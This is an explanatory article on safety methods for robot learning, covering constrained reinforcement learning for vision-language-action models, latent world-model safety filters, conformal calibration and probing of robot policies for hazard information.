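SafeVLA applies this kind of training to VLAs. Its reinforcement learning uses a task reward and a separate safety cost, balanced by a multiplier, so slow episodes and damaging ones can produce different training signals. Its hazard categories for indoor robots include corners, blind spots, fragile objects and dangerous equipment. In the *SafeDojo* tests, SafeVLA beat plain fine-tuning by about six percentage points.

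*VLSA* argues that such training leaves nothing to enforce the limit while the robot is running. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adds that the multiplier changes only after an episode ends, based on that episode's total cost, and that a policy can lower its cost by making less progress on the task.

Hao and colleagues trained four budget methods on their emergency-braking task, along with their own method, which learns a long-term risk value. They started each policy from the same 15 combinations of distance and speed. Three of the budget methods failed to stop in time from at least one start. The fourth always stopped, but its total penalty for braking effort and speed was on average 39% above the optimum. Their own method always stopped and came within 1.05% of the optimum. Its learned boundary between states from which the vehicle can stop in time and states from which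 it cannot closely matched the true one, except in areas rarely visited during training.

Tayal and Nambi replace the budget in VLA training with the safety Bellman equation. A critic estimates S for the action the policy proposes. If the estimate is above the buffer, the update uses only the task reward; otherwise, it uses only the gradient that raises S. Across five navigation and manipulation environments, their method averaged 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher.

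The critic needs a margin for every camera image, but the images had no margin labels. Tayal and Nambi had a vision-language model rate each image on factors such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the robot's room to manoeuvre. They added up the ratings with fixed weights and converted the total to a margin by fitting it to a single label per episode, which stated whether anything unsafe had happened. This requires little labelling, but it labels every image in a bad episode "unsafe", including those from before anything went wrong. A single image also shows little about speed, so the carts at 1.9 m/s and 2.2 m/s would get much the same margin, and the critic can distinguish them only if its input includes speed.

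The safety Bellman equation takes the minimum value over time, but Tayal and Nambi average over the possible outcomes of each action. If an action leads to a value of 0.5 in 99.9% of cases and −1 in the rest, the average is 0.4985 and the action passes the safety check. Their critic can therefore also accept actions that rarely cause severe harm, although clearance at other moments can't offset a collision. Excluding such actions requires using the worst possible next state instead of the average, as Theile and colleagues do in their definition of G. The robot may then refuse to move near people at all, because almost any movement could possibly harm them.

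### FOCAL: learning from a fixed dataset

Learning S by trial and error means causing failures. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, which avoids this by learning only from recordings of safe and unsafe behaviour. "Feasible" here describes a state from which failure can still be avoided, so FOCAL does not estimate whether a command can be executed.

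FOCAL measures hazard instead of margin, so the signs are reversed. A safe state scores −1 and a violation scores 25. A *hazard critic* Q(s, a) estimates the worst score that will follow an action, using the discounted equation with a maximum in place of the minimum. Updating the critic requires the lowest hazard available in the next state. Searching over all possible actions would tend to underestimate this value, because the network's estimates for actions missing from the recordings are unreliable and the search would favor those that are too low.

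A second network, V(s), therefore estimates the low end of the hazard values, using only the recorded actions. Its loss is the squared difference between Q and V, weighted by 0.9 when V is above Q and by 0.1 when V is below. This weighting pulls V down towards the hazard values of the safest recorded actions.

The result is rather cautious. Suppose half of the recorded actions in a state are safe, with a hazard of −1, and the other half cause a violation at the next step, with a hazard of about 25. V then converges to 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 25 = 1.6, and the state counts as unrecoverable because V is positive, even though half the actions are safe. At these settings, about three quarters of the recorded actions must be safe for V to be negative.

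The score of 25 for violations sets how far ahead the critic can detect danger. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a state certain to end in a violation after k steps has a hazard of 26 × 0.99ᵏ − 1, which stays positive for up to 324 steps. If violations scored 1, it would stay positive for only 68. The score also sets the tolerated risk. Training averages over recorded outcomes, so an action with probability p of an immediate violation scores about 26p − 1, and the critic accepts it if p is below roughly 4%.

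Keswani and colleagues train the policy on one critic at a time. For a recorded safe action in a recoverable state, the update raises the estimated reward. In an unrecoverable state, it lowers the estimated hazard. Both updates also keep the policy close to the recorded action. If the critics rate a recorded action as unsafe in a recoverable state, the policy doesn't learn from it. When the policy runs, it proposes 16 actions, drops those with a positive hazard and executes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If all 16 have a positive hazard, it executes the one with the lowest hazard. This procedure follows the decision order given earlier but omits the first step.

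FOCAL was tested on 26 simulated tasks. The table compares it with FISOR, an earlier method with the same kind of hazard critic, and with BCQ-Lag, which limits the expected cost. Rewards are relative to the range in the recordings, and the cost limit is 1.

| Tasks | BCQ-Lag reward / cost | FISOR reward / cost | FOCAL reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9) | 0.52 / 12.58 | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
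| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| MetaDrive driving (9) | 0.59 / 7.48 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

FOCAL and FISOR kept within the limit on every task, and none of the other six methods did. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR in the first two groups of tasks but not in driving, where FOCAL's cost was also higher. BCQ-Lag's average cost exceeded the limit it was designed to meet, so its poor results can't all be due to the weakness of constraining only an average.

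The benchmark grades policies by their average cost, with a limit of 10 units per episode in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, so a policy can pass while regularly violating the constraint. Keswani and colleagues therefore also checked the hazard critic step by step on five tasks, three of which had violations. On those three, the critic had rated the executed action as safe on 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that came before a violation. Across all five, it rated 9% to 32% of safe steps as unsafe. Some of the missed hazards may not be the critic's errors, because the check counts a step as unsafe if a violation occurs at any later point in the episode, even if a later bad choice caused it. Even so, these error rates are too high for the critic to be the only protection for a person nearby.

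### Counting the steps to failure

A controller can also represent danger as the number of steps between a state and failure. The risk value learned by Hao and colleagues is closely related to this number. If a violation is a yes-or-no event and the policy is deterministic, the risk value equals γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.90 ten steps before a violation, 0.05 at 300 steps before, and zero if no violation ever occurs.

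*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network learns something like this from reward alone. An agent had to cross a small grid-world island to a goal, and stepping into water ended the episode with a penalty. The agent saw an image of the whole grid, so it could in principle have worked out the distance to the nearest water. A second agent received that distance as an extra input.

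The agent with only the image learned low values for all actions, whether or not water was near. It stepped back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out. The second agent learned low values beside the water and high values away from it, kept exploring and found the goal. Mani and colleagues attribute the difference to early failures, whose penalties lower the network's estimates everywhere. The agent then stops exploring and never collects the experience that would correct them. The evidence comes from one small environment and from the network's outputs, so it doesn't rule out that larger networks learn such distances, or that this one partly represented them internally.

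The true distance isn't available on most tasks, so the paper trains a separate network to predict it. After each episode, the algorithm labels every state with the number of steps until the first violation, or with a fixed maximum if none occurred. If a cart crashes at step 50, its state at step 47 gets the label 3. The network learns to output a probability for each range of step counts, and the policy receives these probabilities along with its usual input.

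The added input helped all four constrained algorithms in the main comparison. For the algorithm CPO, the success rate in a driving simulator rose from 9% to 47%, and the total cost during training fell by about a quarter. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, CPO dropped the pen 28% less often during training and earned 73% more reward. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the step counts with the expected chance of failure under the current policy. They attribute this to CPO's own cost critic, which already provides that information.

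A step count is based on what happened after similar states in the past, so it doesn't show what the robot could still prevent, as S does. If one cart crashed after three steps because its policy didn't brake, and another because its brakes were too weak, both states get the label 3, although only the first cart could have avoided the crash. Mani and colleagues also point out the opposite error. A robot at the start of a long one-way track that ends in a hazard can't avoid the hazard, but its state looks safe because the hazard is many steps away. Step counts are therefore a useful input to a policy but a poor basis for dropping commands in step 2.

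### Where the estimates run together

Training separate critics doesn't keep reward and safety fully separate. FOCAL uses only one critic to train the policy on each recorded step, but every step updates the same policy network, so the reward and hazard gradients still mix there. With camera images, the policy and the safety critic can also share errors through the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features. Tayal and Nambi give their safety critic its own encoder, but they start it as a copy of the VLA's where one is available, and in some environments they leave it unchanged. If the VLA encoder's features don't capture a glass door, the policy may drive towards the door, and a critic with a copy of that encoder may rate the path as safe. Sharing one encoder saves computation, but training it further for reward could erase details that only the safety estimate needs.

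Labels for infeasible commands are often missing. Brahmanage and colleagues describe simulators that stop as soon as a command exceeds the robot's limits. The environments used by Theile and colleagues end the episode in the same way whether the arm passes a joint limit or hits an obstacle. Like a single failure label for a whole episode, such an ending doesn't distinguish infeasible actions from unsafe ones. A log of commands and measured motions would separate many of these cases and also help detect changes in the robot. For example, if the cart's brakes wear down, the log of the first hard stop would show that a command of −2 m/s² now produces only −1.5. The robot could then correct F, and then S, before any violation occurred. Without F, a hazard critic could be corrected only after new violations.

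Estimates for actions outside the training data are the hardest to trust. Theile and colleagues expect a reward critic trained only on allowed actions to give arbitrary gradients near the edge of the allowed set, where the best action often lies. They avoid this by training the critic on the generator's input z instead of the action. In FOCAL, having more candidate actions could give the policy more chances to find one that the critic wrongly rates as safe. This didn't happen on the tasks that Keswani and colleagues checked, probably because the candidates come from a policy that stays close to the recorded actions. On a hopping robot, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 16 cut the safety cost from 0.40 to zero and raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.83.

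The recordings also need to include dangerous states. When Keswani and colleagues kept only the 20% of recordings with the lowest cost, FOCAL stayed within its limits on all three tasks tested, but the hopping robot's reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27. They couldn't train on only violation-free recordings, because these made up less than 3% of the data. Demonstrations for VLAs, by contrast, usually contain few violations, because operators record tasks done well. If every recorded state scores −1, the equation's only solution is −1 everywhere, and the hazard critic will accept every command.

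## Safety checks inside learned world models

Estimating safety requires a margin for every state and a prediction of where each action leads. For the cart, a few lines of arithmetic give both. For an arm lifting an open bag of sweets, nobody can write equations for how the bag folds and the sweets slide, although a spill is easy to see in a photo. A *latent safety filter* learns both the margin and the prediction from recordings. It uses a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, and checks the predictions for danger before the robot moves.

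### From camera image to executed action

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the method. Each command a policy proposes goes through four steps.

1. An *encoder* turns the camera images and joint readings into a *latent*, the vector of numbers by which the network represents an observation.
2. A *transition model* predicts the next latent from the current one and the proposed command.
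3. A *safety value* network estimates V, the best worst-case margin still to come, from the predicted latent.
4. If the value is above a small positive threshold, the robot executes the command. Otherwise a *backup policy*, trained to keep the value as high as possible, supplies a different one.

During training, a *failure classifier* assigns a positive margin to the latent of a safe image and a negative one to the latent of an image that shows a failure, so people only have to label images as safe or as failures. The value network and the backup policy then learn from predicted sequences. Training starts from a recorded image, tries commands in the world model and applies the safety Bellman equation to the classifier's outputs. The robot doesn't spill anything in this phase, but some of the original recordings must contain spills.

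The labels mark only the failure set, but the safety value can also identify unlabeled states from which the robot cannot recover, because the world model supplies the dynamics. In one simulated run, an arm pushed too hard against two blocks. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier's output turned negative only at step 28, when they had fallen.

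### A car, two blocks and a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, because they could compute the true backward reachable tube for this task. The filter classified 97.6% of states correctly from images, compared with 98.0% for a filter trained on the car's exact position and heading. The image-based backup policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 states in which the car could still avoid it.

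A new filter, trained on the same recordings with all right turns removed, rated states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. It could not distinguish between manoeuvres that nobody had recorded and manoeuvres that the car could not perform.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not topple. A policy trained with a penalty for toppling still knocked a block over in 36% of 50 runs. The latent filter cut this rate to 20%, and the arm lifted its target in all the other runs. A filter that limited the expected risk of toppling, instead of the worst margin, cut the rate only to 28%. A stricter threshold lowered the rate to 22%, but the arm failed to finish 70% of its runs.

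The test with sweets used a real robot arm and 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed an open bag of Skittles spilling. The policy under test had learned from demonstrations in which the bag was secretly sealed, so it lifted the bag by the wrong end. Without the filter, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs and often emptied most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs, and three of those spills were a single sweet each. The filter did not hinder a better policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

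To test how well the filter generalised, Nakamura and colleagues replayed an unsafe recording with other bags. The filter still prevented spills when the appearance changed, with Skittles bags of different colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and more papery. They suggest this is probably because the encoder gives all these bags similar latents, while the transition model has only learned how a Skittles bag moves.

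### Specifying a constraint with an image

A filter of this kind has one fixed failure set, and changing it requires relabeling data and retraining. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user specify what to avoid by giving the robot an image of it. The encoder turns the image into a latent, and the margin is the negative of the similarity between that latent and the current one. The value network takes the image's latent as an extra input. During training, this input comes from randomly chosen recorded images, so the network learns to treat any of them as the forbidden outcome.

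The world model's own latents measured similarity poorly. With them, the filter for a simulated car had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) of only 75.5%. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a small extra network, the *failure projector*, on pairs of images labeled with how close the car's positions were. This raised balanced accuracy across 50 constraint images to 94.2%, close to the 96.5% of a filter trained for one fixed obstacle.

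The user can also set the size of the forbidden region by labeling pairs of images as "close enough to count" or not. With label cutoffs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. In a test with a real arm sweeping chocolates across a table, the researchers supplied an image of a region between two others. The AnySafe value correctly fell as the chocolates entered that region, while three filters trained for fixed regions failed to detect this.

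Similarity here refers to position, because the labels described position. A photo of a broken glass would presumably give this filter the glass's location but no information about breakage. The method also works only for constraint images like those in the world model's training data.

### Hazards outside the training data

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, use "hallucination" to mean a prediction that looks plausible but no longer matches reality. It can start in the encoder, the transition model, or the decoder that turns latents back into images, and an early error grows in later stages.

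*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car had to avoid two regions, but the recordings never showed it entering one of them. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe place. The model had only ever produced images of a car outside that region, so it produced another one. The value network then rated driving into the hazard as a way to reach safety. The search for the best command favors such mistakes. FOCAL avoids this problem by using only recorded actions.

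Their correction, UNISafe, adds five to ten small networks that each predict the next latent. Where recordings are plentiful, the networks agree. Where there are none, nothing forces them to. The measure of disagreement is

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, as they would for a bouncing ball, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each predicts a narrow but different outcome, their average is much wider than any one of them, and u is large. The method then replaces the margin ℓ with

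min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant and ε a threshold. Any transition with u above ε now has a negative margin, so the backup policy learns to keep away from unfamiliar situations as it does from known failures.

The disagreement has to be measured on the transition, meaning the latent together with the command, because the car's predicted latent looks entirely familiar after the imaginary jump. A version that checked only whether latents were familiar reached a balanced accuracy of 78% on the car, compared with 94% for UNISafe.

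| Test | Result | Known failures only | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, 181 difficult starts | Stayed safe | 63% | 82% |
| Simulated removal of a block from a stack, 1,000 starts | Stack fell | 30% | 20% |
| Same task | Unfinished | 1% | 8% |
| Real Jenga tower, 50 replays of recorded collapses | Tower fell | 82% | 8% |

Without a filter, the simulated stack fell in 41% of runs. A variant that did not separate disagreement from ordinary randomness reduced this to 18%, slightly better than UNISafe, but left 28% of runs unfinished.

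Seo and colleagues chose ε from familiar recordings, since recordings of unseen hazards are by definition unavailable. Their guarantee therefore limits false alarms on familiar data, but not the number of real hazards the filter misses. They also propose that the robot halt and call for help if even the backup command leads somewhere unfamiliar, which suits an arm beside a Jenga tower better than a robot that has to keep its balance.

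### When the predictions agree and are wrong

Networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a slippery patch in front of a simulated car. The car moved 1.5 times as fast on the patch as it had in training. The images looked normal, so the disagreement among UNISafe's networks stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

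Cao and Bansal measure the model's error at each step as the distance between the predicted latent and the one observed through the camera a moment later. Their method sets a radius based on recent errors, so the radius widens when the errors grow. It then searches all latents within that radius of the next prediction and rates the command by the lowest safety value it finds. On the slippery patch, the error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time. In the worn-brakes test described earlier, a filter like this might detect that the cart was not slowing as predicted.

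In a test on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, the researchers gave the world model camera images that were ten frames old. Their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best earlier filter. In a simulation where an arm carried a globe past a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures once the world model no longer matched the scene, but it classed so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

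The new method takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 18 for the others. It also has to observe an error before it can respond, so it gives no protection on the first step into a new situation.

### Safe and unsafe states that share a latent

Even a perfect transition model cannot make up for information missing from the latent. A single photo doesn't show the cart's speed, so an encoder that uses only one photo gives the cart the same latent at 1.0 m/s and at 1.9 m/s. Accelerating towards the shelf is safe only at the lower speed, but the filter must accept the command at both speeds or refuse it at both. If it accepts, the faster cart crashes, and if it refuses, the slower cart brakes unnecessarily. A better classifier or a different threshold doesn't help, because the filter's inputs, the latent and the command, are the same at both speeds.

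*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) defines a *fiber* as the set of states that share a latent. A fiber is contaminated for a command if the command is safe from some states in the fiber and unsafe from others.

A safety filter may lack information because the robot's sensors never capture it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary camera cannot measure temperature, and with only that camera, the filter left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. On average it intervened before the limit, but its backup policy had not learned that lifting the pan helps. When the robot also had an infrared camera, it lifted the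 pan every time.

The researchers then trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, and tested the robot without the infrared camera. The robot again lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at more variable temperatures and usually earlier than necessary. The backup policy had learned from the extra training to lift the pan, but the filter still could not determine the wax's temperature.

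The encoder can also discard information that the camera captured. World models learn to predict their own next latent, and they can do this well even if the encoder omits an obstacle. A second encoder can recover information that the first one discarded, but not information that the camera never captured.

### Overlap

Latents are long lists of decimals, so two recorded states almost never have exactly the same one. Contaminated fibers therefore can't be counted directly, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and similar commands into *cells*. They label each recorded transition unsafe if the robot fails during the action or during the backup manoeuvre that follows. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

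| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 5 |

Here 40 of the 100 safe transitions lie in cells B and C, so the overlap is 40%. If a filter makes one decision per cell and accepts nothing unsafe, this is also the smallest share of safe transitions it can refuse.

1. To accept no unsafe transition, the filter has to refuse every cell that contains one, which means B and C.
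2. Refusing a cell also refuses the safe transitions in it. That is 30 + 10 = 40 out of 100, so no such filter can refuse less than 40%.
3. A filter that refuses B and C and accepts A reaches exactly 40% and accepts nothing unsafe, so the bound cannot be improved.

The same argument applies to any number of cells. If cell j holds aⱼ safe and bⱼ unsafe transitions, the overlap is the sum of aⱼ over the cells with bⱼ > 0, divided by the sum of aⱼ over all cells.

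A designer who can tolerate some misses could also accept cell C, which would lower refusals to 30% but let through 5 of the 20 unsafe transitions.

The overlap depends on cell size. With very small cells, each transition has its own cell and the overlap is zero, whatever the latent contains. The overlap is therefore more useful for comparing latents at the same resolution than as an absolute score. A trained classifier can also separate transitions within a cell, as long as their latents differ.

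### Conformal calibration

A learned filter gives each proposed action a danger score and rejects the action if the score reaches a threshold. *Conformal calibration* sets this threshold using unsafe actions held out from training, so that the chance of accepting a new unsafe action stays below a chosen level.

Suppose the filter may have at most a 1% chance of accepting a new hazard, and the designer has 99 held-out hazards. The designer sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores. A new hazard's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts the new hazard only if it ranks lowest, which has a 1 in 100 chance. With 98 held-out hazards, the chance would be 1 in 99, just over 1%, and the designer could stay within the limit only by making the filter refuse everything.

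With n hazards and a miss level δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. Since k must be at least 1, n must be at least 1/δ − 1, so a miss level of 0.1% requires at least 999 hazards. Collecting that many examples is tedious for spilled rice and, for collisions with people, can't be done with real robots and real people.

The argument that every rank is equally likely rests on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new hazards would not change the probabilities. This is a demanding condition:

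- The designer has to fix the encoder and the score before looking at the held-out hazards.
- The new hazards must arise in the same way as the old ones. A filter calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another.
- Ninety-nine frames of the same spill do not count as 99 hazards. Mootz and colleagues took one hazard from each of 598 episodes.
- Using the filter can itself break the condition. Once the backup policy starts to intervene, the robot reaches states that the calibration recordings may not contain, a problem that Cao and Bansal acknowledge for their own guarantee.

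The 1% miss rate is also an average over all the sets of hazards the designer might have collected. If the hazards are independent, about 37% of sets of 99 produce a filter that misses more than 1% of new hazards, and about 14% produce one that misses more than 2%. The rate applies to each hazardous proposal, so a policy that proposes 500 hazardous actions a day would get about five past the filter daily.

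The guarantee holds even when the score is bad, but the filter then refuses more safe actions. Kim and colleagues had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A world model that used only a camera predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the actions that caused a spill. After calibration on 50 spills to a miss level of 12%, the filter using this model refused any action with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more. A filter with an added touch sensor, which could detect whether the bottle was full, could use a higher threshold of 24%.

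With a full bottle, both filters let the robot pour in 14% of 50 trials, close to the chosen level. With an empty bottle, which was harmless to pour, the camera-only filter allowed pouring in 18% of trials and the filter that also used touch allowed it in 60%.

### Where to add the safety labels

In November 2026, Mootz and colleagues used overlap and calibration to compare three ways of building a latent safety filter. A designer can train a classifier on top of an already trained world model, add safety labels to the world model's training, or leave the world model unchanged and train a separate encoder on the labels.

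In the test, a planner pushed a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze, where a block was placed at random in each episode. The encoders received the ball's position and speed as numbers, but the block appeared only in the camera images. An action counted as hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the push or while braking afterwards. All three filters used braking as the backup and a miss level of 2%.

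| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the finished world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model's own training | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the separate encoder, those figures fell to 6% and 1%. The other two filters prevented slightly more wall contacts, mainly by stopping the ball before it made much progress.

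Mootz and colleagues also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The classifier on the finished world model gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The separate encoder's filter was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs. Adding the labels to the world model's training raised its share of correct pairs only from 0% to 10%, perhaps because the label loss competed with the prediction loss. They tried only one weighting of the two losses.

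The separate encoder kept its advantage when the number of latent groups was halved or doubled, but this result comes from one maze and one world model. Besides capturing the relevant information, the encoder apparently put it into a form that a small classifier could use more easily. The same type of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when given the exact positions of the ball and the block, compared with 16.1% with the separate encoder.

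All three filters stayed near the 2% level overall, but the one built on the finished world model accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Its overall rate stayed low because it caught nearly all the collisions with walls, which it could predict from the ball's position and speed. An engineer concerned with one particular hazard, such as a hand on the table, therefore has to calibrate on examples of that hazard, and a 2% level requires at least 49 of them.

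## What robot foundation models encode about danger

A small world model can miss a hazard because its latents mix safe and unsafe states. A VLA is less likely to miss familiar objects, because its internet training covers what babies, vases and petrol cans look like. But a robot can have this information in its network and still drive into the vase. Evidence about danger inside a model can support three different claims:

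- *The information can be decoded.* An observer can compute it from the model's internal numbers.
- *The model uses it.* Changing the information inside the model changes the action.
- *It restrains the action.* The robot moves more safely because of it, for example by slowing down.

Suppose the network that controls a cart encodes the distance to the shelf ahead, and an engineer can read it off. If the network sets the speed only from the cart's recent speeds, the distance has no effect on the motion. If the network uses the distance only to control when a loading fork rises, the cart still hits the shelf at full speed.

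### What probes can establish

To test whether a quantity can be decoded from a model, experimenters run the model on many inputs and record the *activations*, the numbers that one layer produces. They then train a probe to predict the quantity from the activations. A linear probe computes φ(z) = w·z + b, where z is the vector of activations and w and b are learned. Predictions of numerical quantities are usually scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

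A probe can score highly by relying on something that merely accompanies the quantity it is trained to predict. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, trained a probe on π0.5 to predict how much of a task was left, and it reached an R² of 0.95. They then changed the object in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, and showed the model the same images of the robot moving the pear. The robot was making no progress on the instructed task, but the probe's output hardly changed, probably because the probe had learned to rely on the images alone. When they retrained it with swapped instructions labelled "no progress", the probe did respond to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary inputs fell to 0.33.

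A danger probe can fail in the same way. If every dangerous scene in its training data contains a knife, the probe may detect only knives.

A low score isn't conclusive either, because many probes average the activations over all image patches and words. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) cites a finding by Grant and colleagues that this averaging destroys information the action depends on.

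### What steering and behaviour can establish

*Steering* tests whether the model uses the information. The experimenter leaves the input alone and changes the activations. For a linear probe, the smallest change that moves the reading to a target value is

Δz = (target − φ(z)) · w / ‖w‖².

For example, suppose a layer has two activations, z = (1, 1), and a linear probe has weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = 0. The probe's reading is 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7. To raise it to 12, the experimenter adds 5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.6, 0.8) to z, which makes the new reading 3 × 1.6 + 4 × 1.8 = 12. If the robot then behaves as if the probed quantity were 12, the direction w affects its actions.

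Bhardwaj and colleagues used this formula to change π0.5's activations so that a probe would read the task as further along. The change disappeared from the probe readings after the first layer, and the robot did not act as it would at a later stage. Although they could decode progress from the activations, they could not use it to steer the robot. This negative result covers only one direction at one layer, and the model may use progress in some other form. Positive results also need careful interpretation, since a strong push can produce activations that no real input would cause.

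*Activation patching* reduces that problem by copying activations from one real run into another. Wulff and Cangelosi ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, with altered instructions, then replaced the activations of single layers with those from the run with the original instruction. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a word such as "left" had some of the largest effects on the predicted action but barely changed the overall pattern of activations. A hazard could therefore be a small part of the internal state and still strongly affect the robot's action. Patching every layer is slow, and a faster gradient-based approximation agreed closely with it in GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but not in π0.5 (0.09).

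Neither probes nor steering shows that a robot is careful in normal use. Showing that requires comparing its behaviour in scenes that differ only in the hazard, and the harmless version matters as much as the dangerous one. In *HazardArena* (2026), a vision-language model that judged scenes from the image alone refused every scene, safe or unsafe. Behavioural tests have the opposite weakness to probes, because a collision doesn't reveal whether the policy lacked information about the hazard or had it and didn't use it.

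### Motion near babies, vases and crates

*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines a behavioural comparison with an analysis of one model's internals. Its benchmark, OSMA-Bench, has 625 simulated kitchen scenarios in which a mobile robot drives past one of 18 types of obstacle. Six are living, such as a baby or a dog, six are fragile, such as a vase, and six are robust, such as a wooden crate. Seven routes and five kitchen layouts give 35 matched *cells*, and only the obstacle changes within a cell.

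A robot should keep farther from a baby than from a vase, and farther from a vase than from a crate. The *Semantic Sensitivity Index* measures how consistently its motion follows this order.

1. For each run, it takes seven numbers. One is the smallest distance to the obstacle. The others are the mean and the maximum of speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), each divided by the distance to the obstacle at that moment.
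2. It averages each number over the living, the fragile and the robust obstacles in a cell.
3. It compares the three groups in pairs. Without ties, the score is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by 3.
4. It averages the scores over the cells and then over the seven numbers.

If a robot passes crates at 0.3 m, vases at 0.5 m and living obstacles at 0.4 m, two of the three pairs are in the right order, so the score is 0.33. Perfect agreement gives 1, complete reversal gives −1, and a robot that ignores the type of obstacle should average about 0. The index measures only the order, so an extra millimetre of clearance counts as much as an extra metre.

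The four VLAs in the test had trouble with plain collision avoidance. Only 40.6% to 57.8% of their successful runs were free of collisions. Their indices were all negative, from −0.262 for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 to −0.595 for GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of NVIDIA's model. Taken literally, these indices mean that the models moved less carefully around people and pets than around crates.

However, the index uses only the scenarios that all four VLAs completed without a collision, so these scores rest on just 6 of the 35 cells. Elsewhere in the paper, the same runs of one version of π0.5 scored anywhere from −0.232 to +0.070, depending on which 182 to 204 scenarios were counted. The results give no sign that the VLAs were more careful around living things, but there is too little data to establish that they were less careful.

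### What GR00T's backbone contains

The VLAs may have moved this way because they lacked information about the obstacles. Bae and colleagues checked this in GR00T N1.5, whose *backbone*, the part that processes images and language, did not change during robot training. The released model contains only the first 12 layers of its language model, which can feed the action head (the part that generates the motion) but can't produce text. They added the 16 missing layers from a related model, Qwen3-1.7B, and prompted the combined model for a clearance and a speed in each scenario.

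The suggested values had an index of 0.573. They were more cautious near people and pets than near objects, but no more cautious near fragile objects, such as a vase, than near robust ones, such as a crate. The suggested speed averaged 79.9% of normal near both robust and fragile obstacles and 71.3% near living ones. The suggested clearance averaged 11.6 cm for robust obstacles, 10.0 cm for fragile ones and 14.3 cm for living ones.

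The figures 0.573 and −0.595 aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the policy fails to use the information in its backbone. The first covers two suggested values in all 625 scenarios, and the second covers seven measured quantities in six cells. In addition, more than half of the layers that produced the answers came from another model, which may have supplied some of the judgement.

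Bae and colleagues trained a probe on the features that GR00T N1.5 passes to its action head. It identified which of 18 obstacles was present with 61.7% accuracy (100 of 162 image sets), compared with 5.6% for guessing. A similar probe on the vision encoder's output reached 75.3%. They trained each probe on two kitchen layouts and tested it on a third, all on one route, and the instruction never named the obstacle. This is decent evidence that information about the type of obstacle reaches the action head's input. It isn't evidence that the model represents danger, since a probe can tell a baby from a crate even if nothing in the model marks the baby as something to protect. The probe may also have used other cues in the scene.

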